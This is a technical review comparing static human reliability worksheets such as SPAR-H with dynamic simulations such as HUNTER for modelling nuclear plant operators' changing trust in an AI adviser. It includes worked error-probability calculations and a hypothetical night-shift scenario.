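# Simulating operators' changing trust in automated advice: dynamic human reliability models and static worksheets

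## Human error estimates, automated advice and trust

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks that matter for safety, and examines why. Engineers developed it so that risk calculations for a hazardous plant could include its operators as well as its pumps and valves. In most HRA methods, an analyst scores the conditions of a task once, on a worksheet, and computes one probability of failure. Some newer methods simulate a person working through an event step by step. Separate research, mostly by psychologists and human factors engineers, examines why people trust or distrust machines. Both subjects are relevant when a machine advises someone whose mistakes could be dangerous.

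Suppose the pumps that supply feedwater, which carries heat away from a nuclear reactor as it turns to steam, stop during a night shift and alarms fill the screens. An AI adviser, a program that reads the plant's sensors and proposes what to do, makes ten recommendations over the next half-hour. The first six are right. The seventh is to stop a backup pump that the reactor needs, and is wrong because it is based on a failed level sensor. The last three are right. For each recommendation, the operator can act at once or spend three minutes checking it against other instruments and the written procedure. Checking all ten would take the whole half-hour, so the operator has to choose which ones to check.

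In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) discuss a chat interface through which plant staff could ask a large language model about the state of the equipment. They note that users who miss the model's errors may draw wrong conclusions, while users who notice them may trust it less afterwards. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) observe that AI models already diagnose plant states well, but that researchers have discussed much less how to present the results to operators.

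### How a risk assessment counts human failure

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a systematic calculation of accident risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which uses PRAs widely, lists the three questions behind them in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. Analysts answer these questions by laying out event sequences. Each sequence starts with a disturbance, continues through the successes and failures of equipment and people, and ends in a defined state, such as damage to the reactor core. The glossary gives the example of a parachute jump in which the main chute fails, then the reserve chute fails, and the jumper dies.

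A human failure event is the failure of a whole human action, as represented in a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth, in *The Human Failure event*, describe it as the point where the PRA and human reliability analysis (HRA) usually meet. For example, the PRA includes the event "crew fails to start the backup pump", and HRA supplies its human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task or step.

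In an example with invented figures, a plant loses its normal feedwater once in ten years. The backup pumps then fail to start automatically one time in a hundred, and the crew must start them by hand. The analyst puts the HEP for that action at 0.02.

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year

The sequence should therefore happen about once in 50,000 years. The result is a frequency (a likelihood per unit of time) because the first term is a frequency and the HEP is a probability.

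The analyst also has to derive the 0.02. In many methods, the analyst starts with a nominal HEP, a default error rate for that type of task, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as stress or complexity that raise or lower the HEP. If the nominal value is 0.01 and the analyst judges that high stress doubles it, the HEP is 0.02. If confusing displays multiply it by a further five, the HEP becomes 0.1 and the sequence frequency also rises fivefold, to once in 10,000 years. One judgement about displays can change the result this much, which is why the treatment of PSFs is so heavily debated even though it looks like a minor input.

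The NRC sorts human failure events into errors of omission, where someone fails to do a required task, and errors of commission, where someone does the task wrongly or does something unnecessary that harms the plant. Stopping the backup pump on the adviser's seventh recommendation would be an error of commission, even though the operator would have followed the advice exactly and competently.

The probability that an operator carries out a wrong recommendation depends heavily on whether the operator checks it. If a three-minute check exposes the bad sensor 19 times in 20, an operator who checks nine recommendations in ten carries out a wrong one with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. For an operator who checks only half of them, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.525. Both figures are conditional on the adviser being wrong, so an analyst would multiply them by the probability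 of that. The two operators work under the same stress and with the same displays, but they differ in how readily they accept the adviser's recommendations.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used account of that readiness comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either another human or a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Two decades later, Yamani and colleagues still take this as the common definition for work on AI in nuclear plants.

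In the control room, reliance means acting on the adviser's output without an independent check that could show it to be wrong. An operator who glances at the screen, feels satisfied and presses the button has relied on the adviser. So has an operator whose only check is to reread the adviser's explanation, since that could not have revealed a failed sensor.

Earlier writers had blurred trust and reliance. Some defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention, and others as the state of risk that a person ends up in. Lee and See separated the two using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their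 own skill can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator who distrusts the adviser may follow it anyway because four alarms need attention at once, and one who trusts it completely may still check its advice because the shift supervisor insists.

A risk model needs to predict reliance because reliance affects what operators do, such as whether they stop a pump. Trust is useful to the model only so far as it predicts reliance, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. They also concede that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since in practice it comes in degrees.

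According to Lee and See, a person's initial trust in an agent comes from experience in similar situations, reputation and even gossip, and then changes as the person sees how the agent behaves. They group the information people use into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several of these and volatile when it rests on only one. The operator in the night-shift scene knows only that the adviser has been right six times, so the operator's trust could easily change. A colleague who knows that the adviser reads a single level sensor has a reason to check the seventh recommendation regardless of the adviser's record.

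People also differ in how they respond to changes in automation's capability. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust shifted substantially while others' barely changed. They also report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, surprisingly, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. A general disposition to trust is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do at a particular moment. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

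### Calibration and the two errors

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the adviser's actual reliability. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds this reliability, leads people to follow wrong advice, which automation researchers call misuse. Distrust, or trust that falls short of it, leads people to reject correct advice, which researchers call disuse.

Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their account of an Airbus A320 crash, the pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. These cases establish that operators can rely on automation too much or too little, and that both errors can be expensive. They are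 weaker evidence about trust, because an accident record shows what a crew did but does not measure their trust beforehand. A crew that never checked a second instrument may have trusted the first, or may have been busy or tired.

In the night-shift scene, an operator who follows the wrong advice stops the pump. Rejecting correct advice is less dramatic but may be just as dangerous, because an operator who dismisses the third recommendation, a correct one to open a valve, leaves a required task undone. Checking every correct recommendation also uses up time, at three minutes per check. *Dynamic human reliability analysis (HRA)*, a 2020 literature review by Liinasuo, Karanta and Kling from the Finnish research centre VTT, gives 30 minutes to one or two hours as the typical time available for the human actions that a PRA considers before core damage.

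An operator whose trust is well calibrated on average can still miss a bad recommendation. One who correctly believes that the adviser is right nine times in ten, and so checks one recommendation in ten at random, will catch the bad one only a tenth of the time. Lee and See name two further properties that this operator's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. An operator whose trust had high temporal specificity would grow wary as the level reading began to disagree with its neighbours, and so would check the seventh recommendation. Trust of that kind has to change during the event, unlike trust that reflects only the adviser's long-run record.

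### Static and dynamic methods

In a static worksheet method, an analyst scores the conditions of a task once and computes one HEP. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2022) write in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* that HRA developed as a worksheet method to support risk assessments that were themselves static, each a snapshot of possible outcomes. According to Liinasuo and colleagues, a static method does not explain how a change in one PSF at one point affects the other PSFs and later events.

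Static methods adjust for dependence, the amount by which one human failure raises the chance of the next. If two failures each have an HEP of 0.02 and are independent, the probability of both is 0.0004. If the first raises the HEP of the second to 0.2, the joint probability is 0.004, ten times higher. But the analyst typically applies the adjustment to the overall HEP, as Liinasuo and colleagues note, and does not trace the conditions that carry over from one action to the next, such as an operator's trust in a mistaken adviser.

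Dynamic HRA simulates an operator and a plant together and updates the operator's condition as the event unfolds. The plant model advances by a short interval and produces new temperatures, levels and alarms, which the program uses to recalculate the PSFs. The virtual operator then attempts the next action, with a chance of failure that depends on the current PSFs, and the result feeds back into the plant model. The analyst runs the event many times and counts how often it goes wrong. The simulation can also provide information that a worksheet does not readily give, such as how long the crew takes and where its workload peaks.

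Interest in such simulation grew after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. Liinasuo and colleagues explain that HRA had conventionally covered periods of up to 24 hours, whereas by one estimate the core of Unit 3 became uncovered some 37 hours after the earthquake. A single score for stress or fatigue is hard to defend over that long a period, but easier to defend over the half hour of the night-shift scene. Boring and colleagues, who build such a simulation, acknowledge that dynamic HRA can be considerably more complex to set up and will succeed only if it gives risk analysts a true benefit.

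The Finnish reviewers found that authors do not always define "dynamic", and that they sometimes apply it to the situations under study and sometimes to the method. Even a method that simulates a changing plant can hold the operator's trust constant.

### Four ways to predict reliance

This raises the question of whether simulating how an operator's trust changes during an event predicts reliance on automated or AI advice better than a worksheet does. There are four main positions on how to proceed.

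One option is to keep the static worksheet. An analyst can treat the quality of the advice and the operator's general attitude to it as fixed influences on the human error probability (HEP), within a method such as SPAR-H, which multiplies a nominal error rate by values for performance shaping factors. The NRC staff's IDHEAS-ECA also comes with worksheets, along with software that calculates the HEP. A risk model takes one number per human failure event, so it may only be able to use an average over early and late recommendations. There is also a psychological argument for the worksheet. Yamani and colleagues describe a model by Hoff and Bashir that separates a person's general disposition to trust, the effects of the current situation, and the trust learned from experience with the system. An analyst can score disposition and much of the situation in advance, so only learned trust clearly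 needs updating during the event.

Another approach is to simulate an operator following a procedure. HUNTER, from Idaho National Laboratory, moves a virtual operator through written steps and recalculates the human error probability (HEP) as it goes. Lee and See's review gives this approach some support. They argue that trust matters less in stable, procedure-based settings and more where procedures cannot guide behaviour. Control room operators work from procedures, but the argument would be weaker if an automated adviser proposed actions outside those procedures or in a different order.

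A third approach simulates what crew members notice, how they diagnose the fault, and how they choose what to do. IDAC is the main example. The simulated crew would receive a wrong recommendation as one more piece of information, which it could weigh against its other readings.

The remaining position is to model trust as a changing quantity. The modeller gives the virtual operator a trust state, which is a number or category for current trust, and an update rule, which is a formula that changes the state after each experience with the adviser. Six correct recommendations would raise the number, and a seventh would lower it once it was found to be wrong. This approach fits the night-shift scene most directly but needs the most evidence, because someone has to show how fast real operators' trust changes and that their checking changes with it. That evidence was still missing for nuclear plants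 and language models in June 2025, when Yamani and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to study the particular risks of plant operation in relation to trust in such models.

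## Static worksheets: trust as a fixed influence on error

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a worksheet method that Idaho National Laboratory developed and the NRC published. It has no factor called trust. An analyst who thinks an operator's trust in an AI adviser matters has to include it in one of the existing factors, add a new factor, or treat it as a form of dependence.

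### How SPAR-H produces a number

The worksheet separates diagnosis from action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking in a task, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act. Action covers physically carrying it out, such as pressing a button. The 2005 SPAR-H manual by Gertman, Blackman and colleagues gives diagnosis a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action a nominal HEP of 0.001. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts to include both parts by default, because most human failure events in a plant's risk model involve much more thought than turning a switch.

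The analyst then rates eight PSFs. Each rating has a multiplier, and a nominal rating leaves the HEP unchanged. The table lists the largest multipliers for diagnosis in the 2005 manual. It omits two ratings, inadequate time and an operator unfit for duty, which set the HEP directly to 1.

| PSF | What the analyst rates | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Time available compared with time needed | 10 |
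| Stress | Conditions that impede the operator, such as overload or noise | 5 |
| Complexity | Difficulty and ambiguity of the task | 5 |
| Experience and training | Practice with this kind of event | 10 |
| Procedures | Whether instructions exist, and how good they are | 50 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Displays, controls and software | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness, distraction | 5 |
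| Work processes | Supervision, communication, safety culture | 2 |

Most of the PSFs also have ratings that lower the HEP, for instance when there is plenty of spare time. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to move a PSF away from nominal only if they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance in that event. Many worksheets should therefore have only two or three ratings other than nominal.

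In the night-shift scene, the human failure event is that the operator stops the backup pump after the adviser's seventh recommendation, which is wrong. The diagnosis part is the failure to recognise that the recommendation comes from a failed sensor. Whaley and colleagues give unexpected alarms and anomalous readings as examples of high stress, so the analyst rates stress as high, which doubles the HEP. The adviser does not display which sensor it used, so the analyst also rates the interface as poor, which multiplies the HEP by 10. Everything else is nominal.

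Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

Either part: 0.2 + 0.002 − (0.2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.202

The action part, in which the operator stops the pump by accident, hardly matters here. When the adviser is wrong, this operator stops the pump about one time in five.

A different analyst could reach a much higher diagnosis HEP from the same facts. Whaley and colleagues place failed and faulty instruments under "missing/misleading", the interface rating with a multiplier of 50, which would make the HEP 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1. The first analyst could reply that the neighbouring instruments still read correctly, so an operator who looked could have found the information.

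Multiplying several adverse ratings can also give a result above 1, which no probability can be. If the operators have had little training with the adviser (a multiplier of 10) on top of high stress and a poor interface, the product of the multipliers is 200 and the diagnosis HEP comes to 2. SPAR-H has a correction formula for this, in which N is the nominal HEP and P is the product of the multipliers:

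HEP = (N × P) ÷ (N × (P − 1) + 1)

With N = 0.01 and P = 200, the corrected HEP is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of failure, instead of the probability, by P, so nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99. As P grows, the HEP approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

The manual and the later guidance differ on when to use the formula. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues apply it when three or more PSFs are negative, and Whaley and colleagues apply it when the HEP would otherwise exceed 1. Under both rules, the HEP can fall when conditions get worse. For example, high stress and a misleading interface give an uncorrected HEP of 1. Adding poor work processes, with a multiplier of 2, triggers the correction under either rule and lowers the HEP to 0.67. An analyst can avoid this by applying the formula to every worksheet, which gives 0.50 before the addition and 0.67 after it.

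Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.00001 for any single HEP. They note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of roughly one in a million per hour, so an HEP near one in a million leaves out causes of failure at least as likely as the error itself. The same floor should apply when an analyst lowers the HEP because an excellent adviser provides a clear display and a quick diagnosis.

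### Where trust could enter

An analyst could account for trust under training. Whaley and colleagues allow a low rating when training does not cover the situation, which would apply to a crew that has practised only with a correct adviser. Work processes would suit a case where supervisors expect crews to follow the adviser without argument. The interface is a natural choice if the adviser presents every recommendation with equal confidence and without showing the evidence behind it.

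Fitness for duty includes overconfidence, but Whaley and colleagues mean operators' overconfidence in their own abilities. Operators like this may well be less inclined to follow a machine.

The choice of how to represent overtrust affects the result. The table below starts from high stress and a poor interface, then represents the same overtrusting operator in three ways. The correction formula applies to every row, so the starting value is 0.17 instead of 0.2.

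| Where the analyst puts the overtrust | Change in rating | Diagnosis HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 0.17 |
| Work processes | Nominal to poor (×2) | 0.29 |
| Interface | Poor to misleading (×10 to ×50) | 0.50 |
| Training | Nominal to low (×10) | 0.67 |

Using all three PSFs would count one influence three times, which Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn against. They advise analysts to decide which PSF is the main driver and rate only that one as negative, but in 2011 they had no reason to say which PSF covers trust.

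An added factor for trust would avoid that choice, but the analyst would need a multiplier for it. The two invented operators in the previous section, who differ only in how often they check the adviser, have HEPs of 0.145 and 0.525, which gives a multiplier of about 3.6. To use such a multiplier in a real assessment, someone would have to observe how often real crews check the adviser.

The added factor would also have to raise the HEP for some errors and lower it for others. A better interface lowers the HEP for almost any task, but more trust makes the operator more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. The analyst would need one worksheet for stopping the pump on the wrong seventh recommendation and another for ignoring the correct third recommendation to open a valve. High trust would have a multiplier above 1 on the first worksheet and below 1 on the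 second.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models an action through five kinds of mental and team work: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. The analyst selects the ways in which each could fail and the conditions that make failure more likely. Trust is not one of the five, so an analyst would model an operator's acceptance of a bad recommendation as a failure of understanding or decisionmaking. An NRC paper, *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, states that the method covers all the influencing factors in existing HRA methods. That does not establish how far to raise the HEP for an operator who has stopped checking an AI adviser.

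In a research letter on adaptive automation, which does more or less depending on conditions such as the operator's workload, the NRC lists complacency among the difficulties that often arise in highly automated systems, along with lost situation awareness and declining manual skill. The letter is separate from IDHEAS, and the NRC does not treat such letters as regulatory guidance, so an analyst cannot take a multiplier for over-reliance from it.

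IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of some factors where SPAR-H multiplies them, which would help with trust. The NRC commissioned a review of the technical basis for IDHEAS-ECA's arithmetic. If two factors have multipliers of 2 and 10, multiplication gives 20. Addition counts only each factor's excess over 1, so it gives 1 + 1 + 9, or 11. When trust partly overlaps with training or interface quality, addition exaggerates their combined effect less.

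### Trust as dependence

Trust may be better modeled as dependence than as any PSF. SPAR-H takes its five levels of dependence from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method in Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook. In the formulas below, N is the later task's HEP on its own, and the result is its HEP after the earlier task has failed. The last column uses N = 0.05, the chance in the night-shift scene that a three-minute check misses the bad sensor.

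| Level | Formula | HEP if N = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.098 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.186 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.525 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of certain failure and independent performance. At the low level, the later task is certain to fail one time in 20 and has its ordinary HEP the other 19 times. Certain failure has a weight of one in seven at the moderate level and one in two at the high level.

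The earlier calculation for an operator who checks only some recommendations has this form, with the share of advice left unchecked as the share of cases in which failure is certain. Checking half the recommendations matches THERP's high dependence, and checking nine in ten falls between low and moderate. An analyst can therefore read a dependence level as the share of advice that the operator accepts without checking. Whaley and colleagues' definition of dependence allows this reading because the earlier event can be a hardware failure as well as a human one.

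To choose a level of dependence, the analyst considers whether the same crew performs both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between. Whaley and colleagues warn against setting the level mechanically from these four conditions. They regard dependence between whole human failure events as the exception. It needs a psychological cause, usually a mistaken understanding of the plant that persists from one event to the next. Misleading feedback or disbelief in correct instruments can be such a cause, and a trusted automated adviser with a faulty sensor could easily produce both. Information from any source breaks the dependence if it is enough to correct the operator's understanding.

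In their advice on second checkers, who stand beside an operator and check the work, Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. An operator reviewing an AI adviser's recommendations is in a similar position. By this reasoning, a written checklist that sends the operator to an instrument the adviser does not use should justify a lower level of dependence.

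The NRC has since developed a dependence model for IDHEAS that identifies which failure modes and influencing factors the first failure changes for later actions. For the night shift, the analyst would record that the wrong recommendation had left the operator with a false belief about the water level, then work out how that belief affects the decision to restart the pump. This explains more than a dependence level does, but the analyst still has to work it out in advance for each pair of events.

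### The case for keeping the worksheet

A worksheet leaves a record that someone else can check. A regulator who thinks the interface was misleading rather than poor can change one rating and recalculate the HEP by hand. Whaley and colleagues also ask analysts to write down their reasons when they rate work processes or depart from the usual dependence level. Disagreements about a simulated operator are harder to trace, because the cause may be a rule that the model applies hundreds of times in each run.

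SPAR-H also has the advantage of being easy to use and widespread among industry and regulators, according to Boring and Blackman's 2007 paper on where its multipliers came from. Boring and colleagues report that it has also been used in oil and gas. An analyst needs only eight ratings, and Whaley and colleagues provide an "insufficient information" rating, equal to nominal, for anything the analyst cannot judge. A model of changing trust, by contrast, needs a starting value, a rate of gain and a rate of loss, each based on observations of real crews.

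The worksheet also suits the predictions that a risk assessment needs. Whaley and colleagues observe that analysts cannot know which individual will face the event, and that people handle stress differently. Trust also varies between people, and the analyst wants the average HEP across all of a plant's crews. For a single wrong recommendation, the HEP increases linearly with the share of advice that operators accept unchecked, so the average share gives the correct average HEP, however much the crews vary. The average share is not enough when one accident sequence contains two wrong recommendations, because the crew that accepted one is likely to accept the other. Dependence levels are designed for this situation.

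William Galyean, a co-author of the 2011 guidance, has argued that as few as three broad factors may account for most of human performance. The overlap among existing PSFs gives this some indirect support. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, reports that HRA methods use anything from a few PSFs to more than 50, and that the PSFs in almost every set depend on one another. Whaley and colleagues also warn about double counting, since one difficult task can look like a problem of time, complexity, stress or training. If trust mostly follows from training, interface design and workload, a separate trust value would add little and could count those factors twice.

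I think the argument is weaker for AI advice than for ordinary control room tasks.

Two crews with the same training, displays and workload can differ in how readily they accept a recommendation if one of them saw the adviser fail last month. Broad factors that describe working conditions would give both crews the same HEP.

### Objections from AI systems

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the difficulties of using static HRA when AI assists the operator. They draw on their own experience and on interviews, and do not test any method on crews. A worksheet user can answer some of their objections more easily than others.

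Worksheets have a fixed set of factors, and none of them is for AI. Skogstad and colleagues suggest using the factors for interface, complexity or training, or even teamwork if people come to treat the AI more like a colleague. They add that the developers of these methods did not set the multipliers with AI in mind, and that the ideal static solution would be new task types and factors. However, a simulation also needs numbers for AI.

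They also argue that analysts are unlikely to understand an AI system fully, since models with millions or billions of parameters may fail in unexpected ways. A worksheet user needs to know how often the adviser is wrong and how easily an operator could notice, but not how the adviser works. Testing can estimate both for foreseeable faults such as a failed sensor, but not for kinds of error that nobody thought to test. A simulation of the operator would lack the same estimates.

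A system that keeps learning raises a different problem, because any analysis of it soon goes out of date. The plant could fix the adviser's version and repeat the worksheets at each update, which is practical because worksheets take little effort. But the adviser could not then learn between updates, and Skogstad and colleagues say that an AI system must be free to learn and change for users to get its full capabilities.

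Skogstad and colleagues are most concerned that the operator's role may drift. As an AI adviser improves, operators may trust it more, react more slowly and become less likely to take control, until they no longer really make the decisions they are supposed to make. Skogstad and colleagues consider supervisory roles a good fit for many current uses of HRA, but they warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely act and must suddenly step in. If the drift takes months, an analyst could follow it by observing crews in a training simulator every year and raising the dependence level when crews check the advice less. This is reasonable for slow change if the plant actually makes the observations, but it does not cover an operator whose trust changes between the sixth recommendation and the eighth.

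Skogstad and colleagues also list indirect effects, such as training that lags behind a changing system, or a profession that loses status as machines take over its skills. They cite the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger's remark that pilots have gone from one step below an astronaut to one step above a bus driver. On a worksheet, these effects fit naturally under work processes and training. Skogstad and colleagues expect analysts to find them through interviews and observation. A simulation of a half-hour event would have to take them as starting conditions, so it has no advantage over a worksheet here.

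Change within an event is harder to represent on a worksheet. An analyst can fill in one sheet for advice that arrives before the operator discovers an error and another for advice that arrives afterwards. But with ten recommendations, any of which might be wrong, and an operator who may or may not notice, there are too many sheets to manage. Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, note that SPAR-H was not designed for a continuous stream of event data. It gives the probability that an operator performs an action, but a simulation also requires the time of the action. In earlier work for the same programme, researchers had converted SPAR-H's complexity ratings into typical action times of 5, 15 or 45 minutes, but they kept the ratings constant during each run. HUNTER, the simulation that Boring and colleagues later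 developed, recalculates the complexity multiplier from plant conditions as the event unfolds.

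## HUNTER: simulating an operator who follows procedures

HUNTER (Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability), Idaho National Laboratory's simulation of an operator following procedures, takes its PSFs from SPAR-H, so much of its arithmetic resembles the worksheet's. A worksheet gives one HEP for a whole task, but HUNTER calculates an HEP and a time for every step, and the time spent on one step changes the plant conditions at the next.

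### How the program developed

Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024) write in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide* that the laboratory began serious work on dynamic HRA in 2014. HUNTER 1, from 2016, was a set of research methods that were not combined in a single program. The researchers tried it on a simulated station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating current. HUNTER 2, from 2022, combined the methods in one program with three modules. The individual module holds the virtual operator's condition, such as stress and fatigue. The task module holds the procedures, and the environment module is the plant model. A scheduler synchronizes the three modules.

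Later work mostly connected HUNTER to other tools. HUNTER 2.1 ran with the Rancor Microworld Simulator, which simulates a simplified pressurised water reactor. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2025) report in *Rancor-HUNTER* that beginners can produce useful data on Rancor after 30 minutes of training. HUNTER 2.2 added walking distances, which would matter if the only independent check on an AI adviser were a gauge in another building. HUNTER 3, released in September 2024, is packaged with Rancor, and its virtual operator can follow a procedure while keeping a plant value within limits.

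In 2023, the developers also put a reduced version of HUNTER inside EMRALD, a program that simulates hardware failures for risk assessments. In EMRALD-HUNTER, a risk analyst represents a human failure event by choosing from a library of ready-made procedures, which spares the analyst most of the detail. HRA specialists build and refine the library in the full version of HUNTER. If the library ever included assumptions about how readily operators accept advice, the specialists would have to show them to the risk analyst, who would not have chosen them.

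### One step of a run

In a 2022 paper on the procedure-driven simulation, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues work through a step in an emergency procedure that tells the operator to check that pressure in the containment building has stayed below 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The left column of the procedure gives the instruction, and the right column gives the response if the plant does not meet the condition.

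The plant model advances to the current time and returns a pressure of 11.2 psig. The program compares this with the limit and finds that the condition has failed, so the operator should move to the right column, verify that the containment sprays are running, and stop the reactor coolant pumps.

GOMS-HRA then supplies the time and the error rate. It is named after GOMS (Goals, Operators, Methods and Selection rules), an older technique for analysing how people use computer interfaces. GOMS-HRA breaks a procedure step into elementary tasks of six types: acting on a control, checking an indicator, retrieving a value, giving or receiving an instruction, selecting a setting, and making a decision, with a separate category for waiting. The pressure step is a single check in the control room, with an average time of 24.5 seconds, a standard deviation of 6.8 seconds and a nominal HEP of 0.01. The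 times come from experiments with real operators in the laboratory's simulator, and the HEPs from THERP.

The program then applies the PSFs, which change both the time and the HEP. In the paper's example, the adjusted check takes 44.3 seconds. If stress doubles the HEP, that raises it to 0.02.

In the 2022 version of HUNTER, a step failed if its HEP exceeded a threshold set by the analyst. With a threshold of 0.05, a step with an HEP of 0.04 would never fail and one with an HEP of 0.06 would always fail. HUNTER 3 instead draws errors at random from the error rates, so a step with an HEP of 0.02 should fail in about one run in 50.

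In the 2022 version, a virtual operator who fails a step either repeats it and loses time or takes the wrong branch, for example by carrying on down the left column with the coolant pumps still running. The analyst chooses which of these happens, and the developers admit that they had no rule for making the choice.

Finally, the clock moves forward by the time the step took, and the plant model catches up. Boring, Lew and colleagues express the cycle as two equations, in which *h* stands for human actions and *s* for the state of the plant:

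h(t+1) = h(h(t); s(t))

s(t+1) = s(s(t); h(t))

The operator's next action and the plant's next state both depend on the current action and the current plant state. An operator who takes five minutes to respond faces more alarms than one who takes one minute, and the resulting stress may slow the operator further. A plant model that is only given a response time estimated in advance, such as one to five minutes, misses this effect. A simulation captures it only if the operator and plant models exchange information throughout the run. *Human Error and Performance Modeling With Virtual Operator Model (HUNTER)* (Lew, Boring and Ulrich, 2023) couples HUNTER and Rancor in this way.

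Repeating the run many times gives a distribution of outcomes. In tests of HUNTER 2.1, the virtual operator handled a loss of feedwater in all 500 runs, in 302 seconds on average. It completed a reactor startup in 404 of 500 runs, in 733 seconds on average, and made errors in 10 of 8,078 attempted actions. A step with an HEP of 0.001 produces, on average, half an error in 500 runs, so the developers plan for thousands of runs to capture rare errors. They use Rancor partly because it can run much faster than real time.

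### Computing complexity from the plant

On a SPAR-H worksheet, an analyst judges how complex a task is. HUNTER 1 computed the complexity multiplier from plant data instead, using an equation that the researchers fitted by regression. Boring and colleagues published it in 2022:

Complexity = 1.26754 × LOOP + 1.26743 × LODG + 1.26753 × LOB − 0.00025 × temperature − 0.00507 × power + 1.65116

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the multiplier |
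|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 1 if the plant has lost offsite power, otherwise 0 | Adds 1.27 |
| LODG | 1 if it has lost its diesel generators, otherwise 0 | Adds 1.27 |
| LOB | 1 if it has lost its batteries, otherwise 0 | Adds 1.27 |
| Temperature | Core temperature | Subtracts 0.025 per 100 degrees |
| Power | Reactor power level | Subtracts 0.507 at a value of 100 |
| 1.65116 | Constant | Sets the starting level |

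The paper does not state units, but the results make sense if temperature is in degrees Fahrenheit and power is a percentage. At 600 degrees and full power with every electrical supply working, the multiplier is 1.65 − 0.15 − 0.51, or 0.99, almost SPAR-H's nominal value of 1. With all three supplies lost and the reactor shut down at the same temperature, it is about 5.3, close to SPAR-H's maximum of 5. The three coefficients for lost supplies are nearly identical, so their combined effect depends on how many supplies are lost and hardly at all on which ones.

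The temperature term is odd because a hotter core slightly lowers the complexity. The effect is too small to matter much, and in a regression the terms for lost supplies may already account for most of the difficulty.

The equation suits the blackout but would capture little of the night-shift scene. In that scene, the pumps that feed the steam generators have stopped, but offsite power, diesels and batteries all work. Once the reactor shuts down and cools to 550 degrees, the multiplier is 1.51. It would stay close to that value whether the AI adviser agreed with the other instruments or contradicted them, even though a contradiction is what makes the seventh recommendation hard to judge.

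Not every later version included this calculation. In the 2022 module for PSFs, which Park, Boring and colleagues describe in a companion paper, the analyst set complexity by hand and it stayed fixed. Only stress, fitness for duty and available time could change automatically. The researchers based the fitness-for-duty multiplier on a curve fitted to injury and accident data by hours on shift, with a maximum of 5. By 2025, according to Ulrich and colleagues, an analyst could give any PSF a fixed multiplier, have it change when certain plant conditions occurred, or choose from several functions that computed it during the run.

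### How stress builds up and carries over

The same 2022 module uses lag and linger to link a PSF in one task to the tasks that follow. Lag means that a PSF takes time to reach its full effect, and linger means that its effect continues after the task that caused it has ended.

The researchers modelled both for stress, using hormone studies. In one study, cortisol rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and peaked after 60 minutes. In the other, corticosterone fell back to normal over 180 minutes. HUNTER applies these curves to the SPAR-H stress multiplier only when stress makes performance worse.

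The paper gives an example with two tasks, each with a stress multiplier of 2. One lasts 200 seconds, which is too short for stress to build up fully, and its multiplier reaches 1.648. The other lasts 600 seconds and reaches 1.781. Both published values fit this formula, in which K is the full multiplier and t is the time in seconds:

Multiplier = 1 + (K − 1) × ln(t + 1) ÷ ln(3601)

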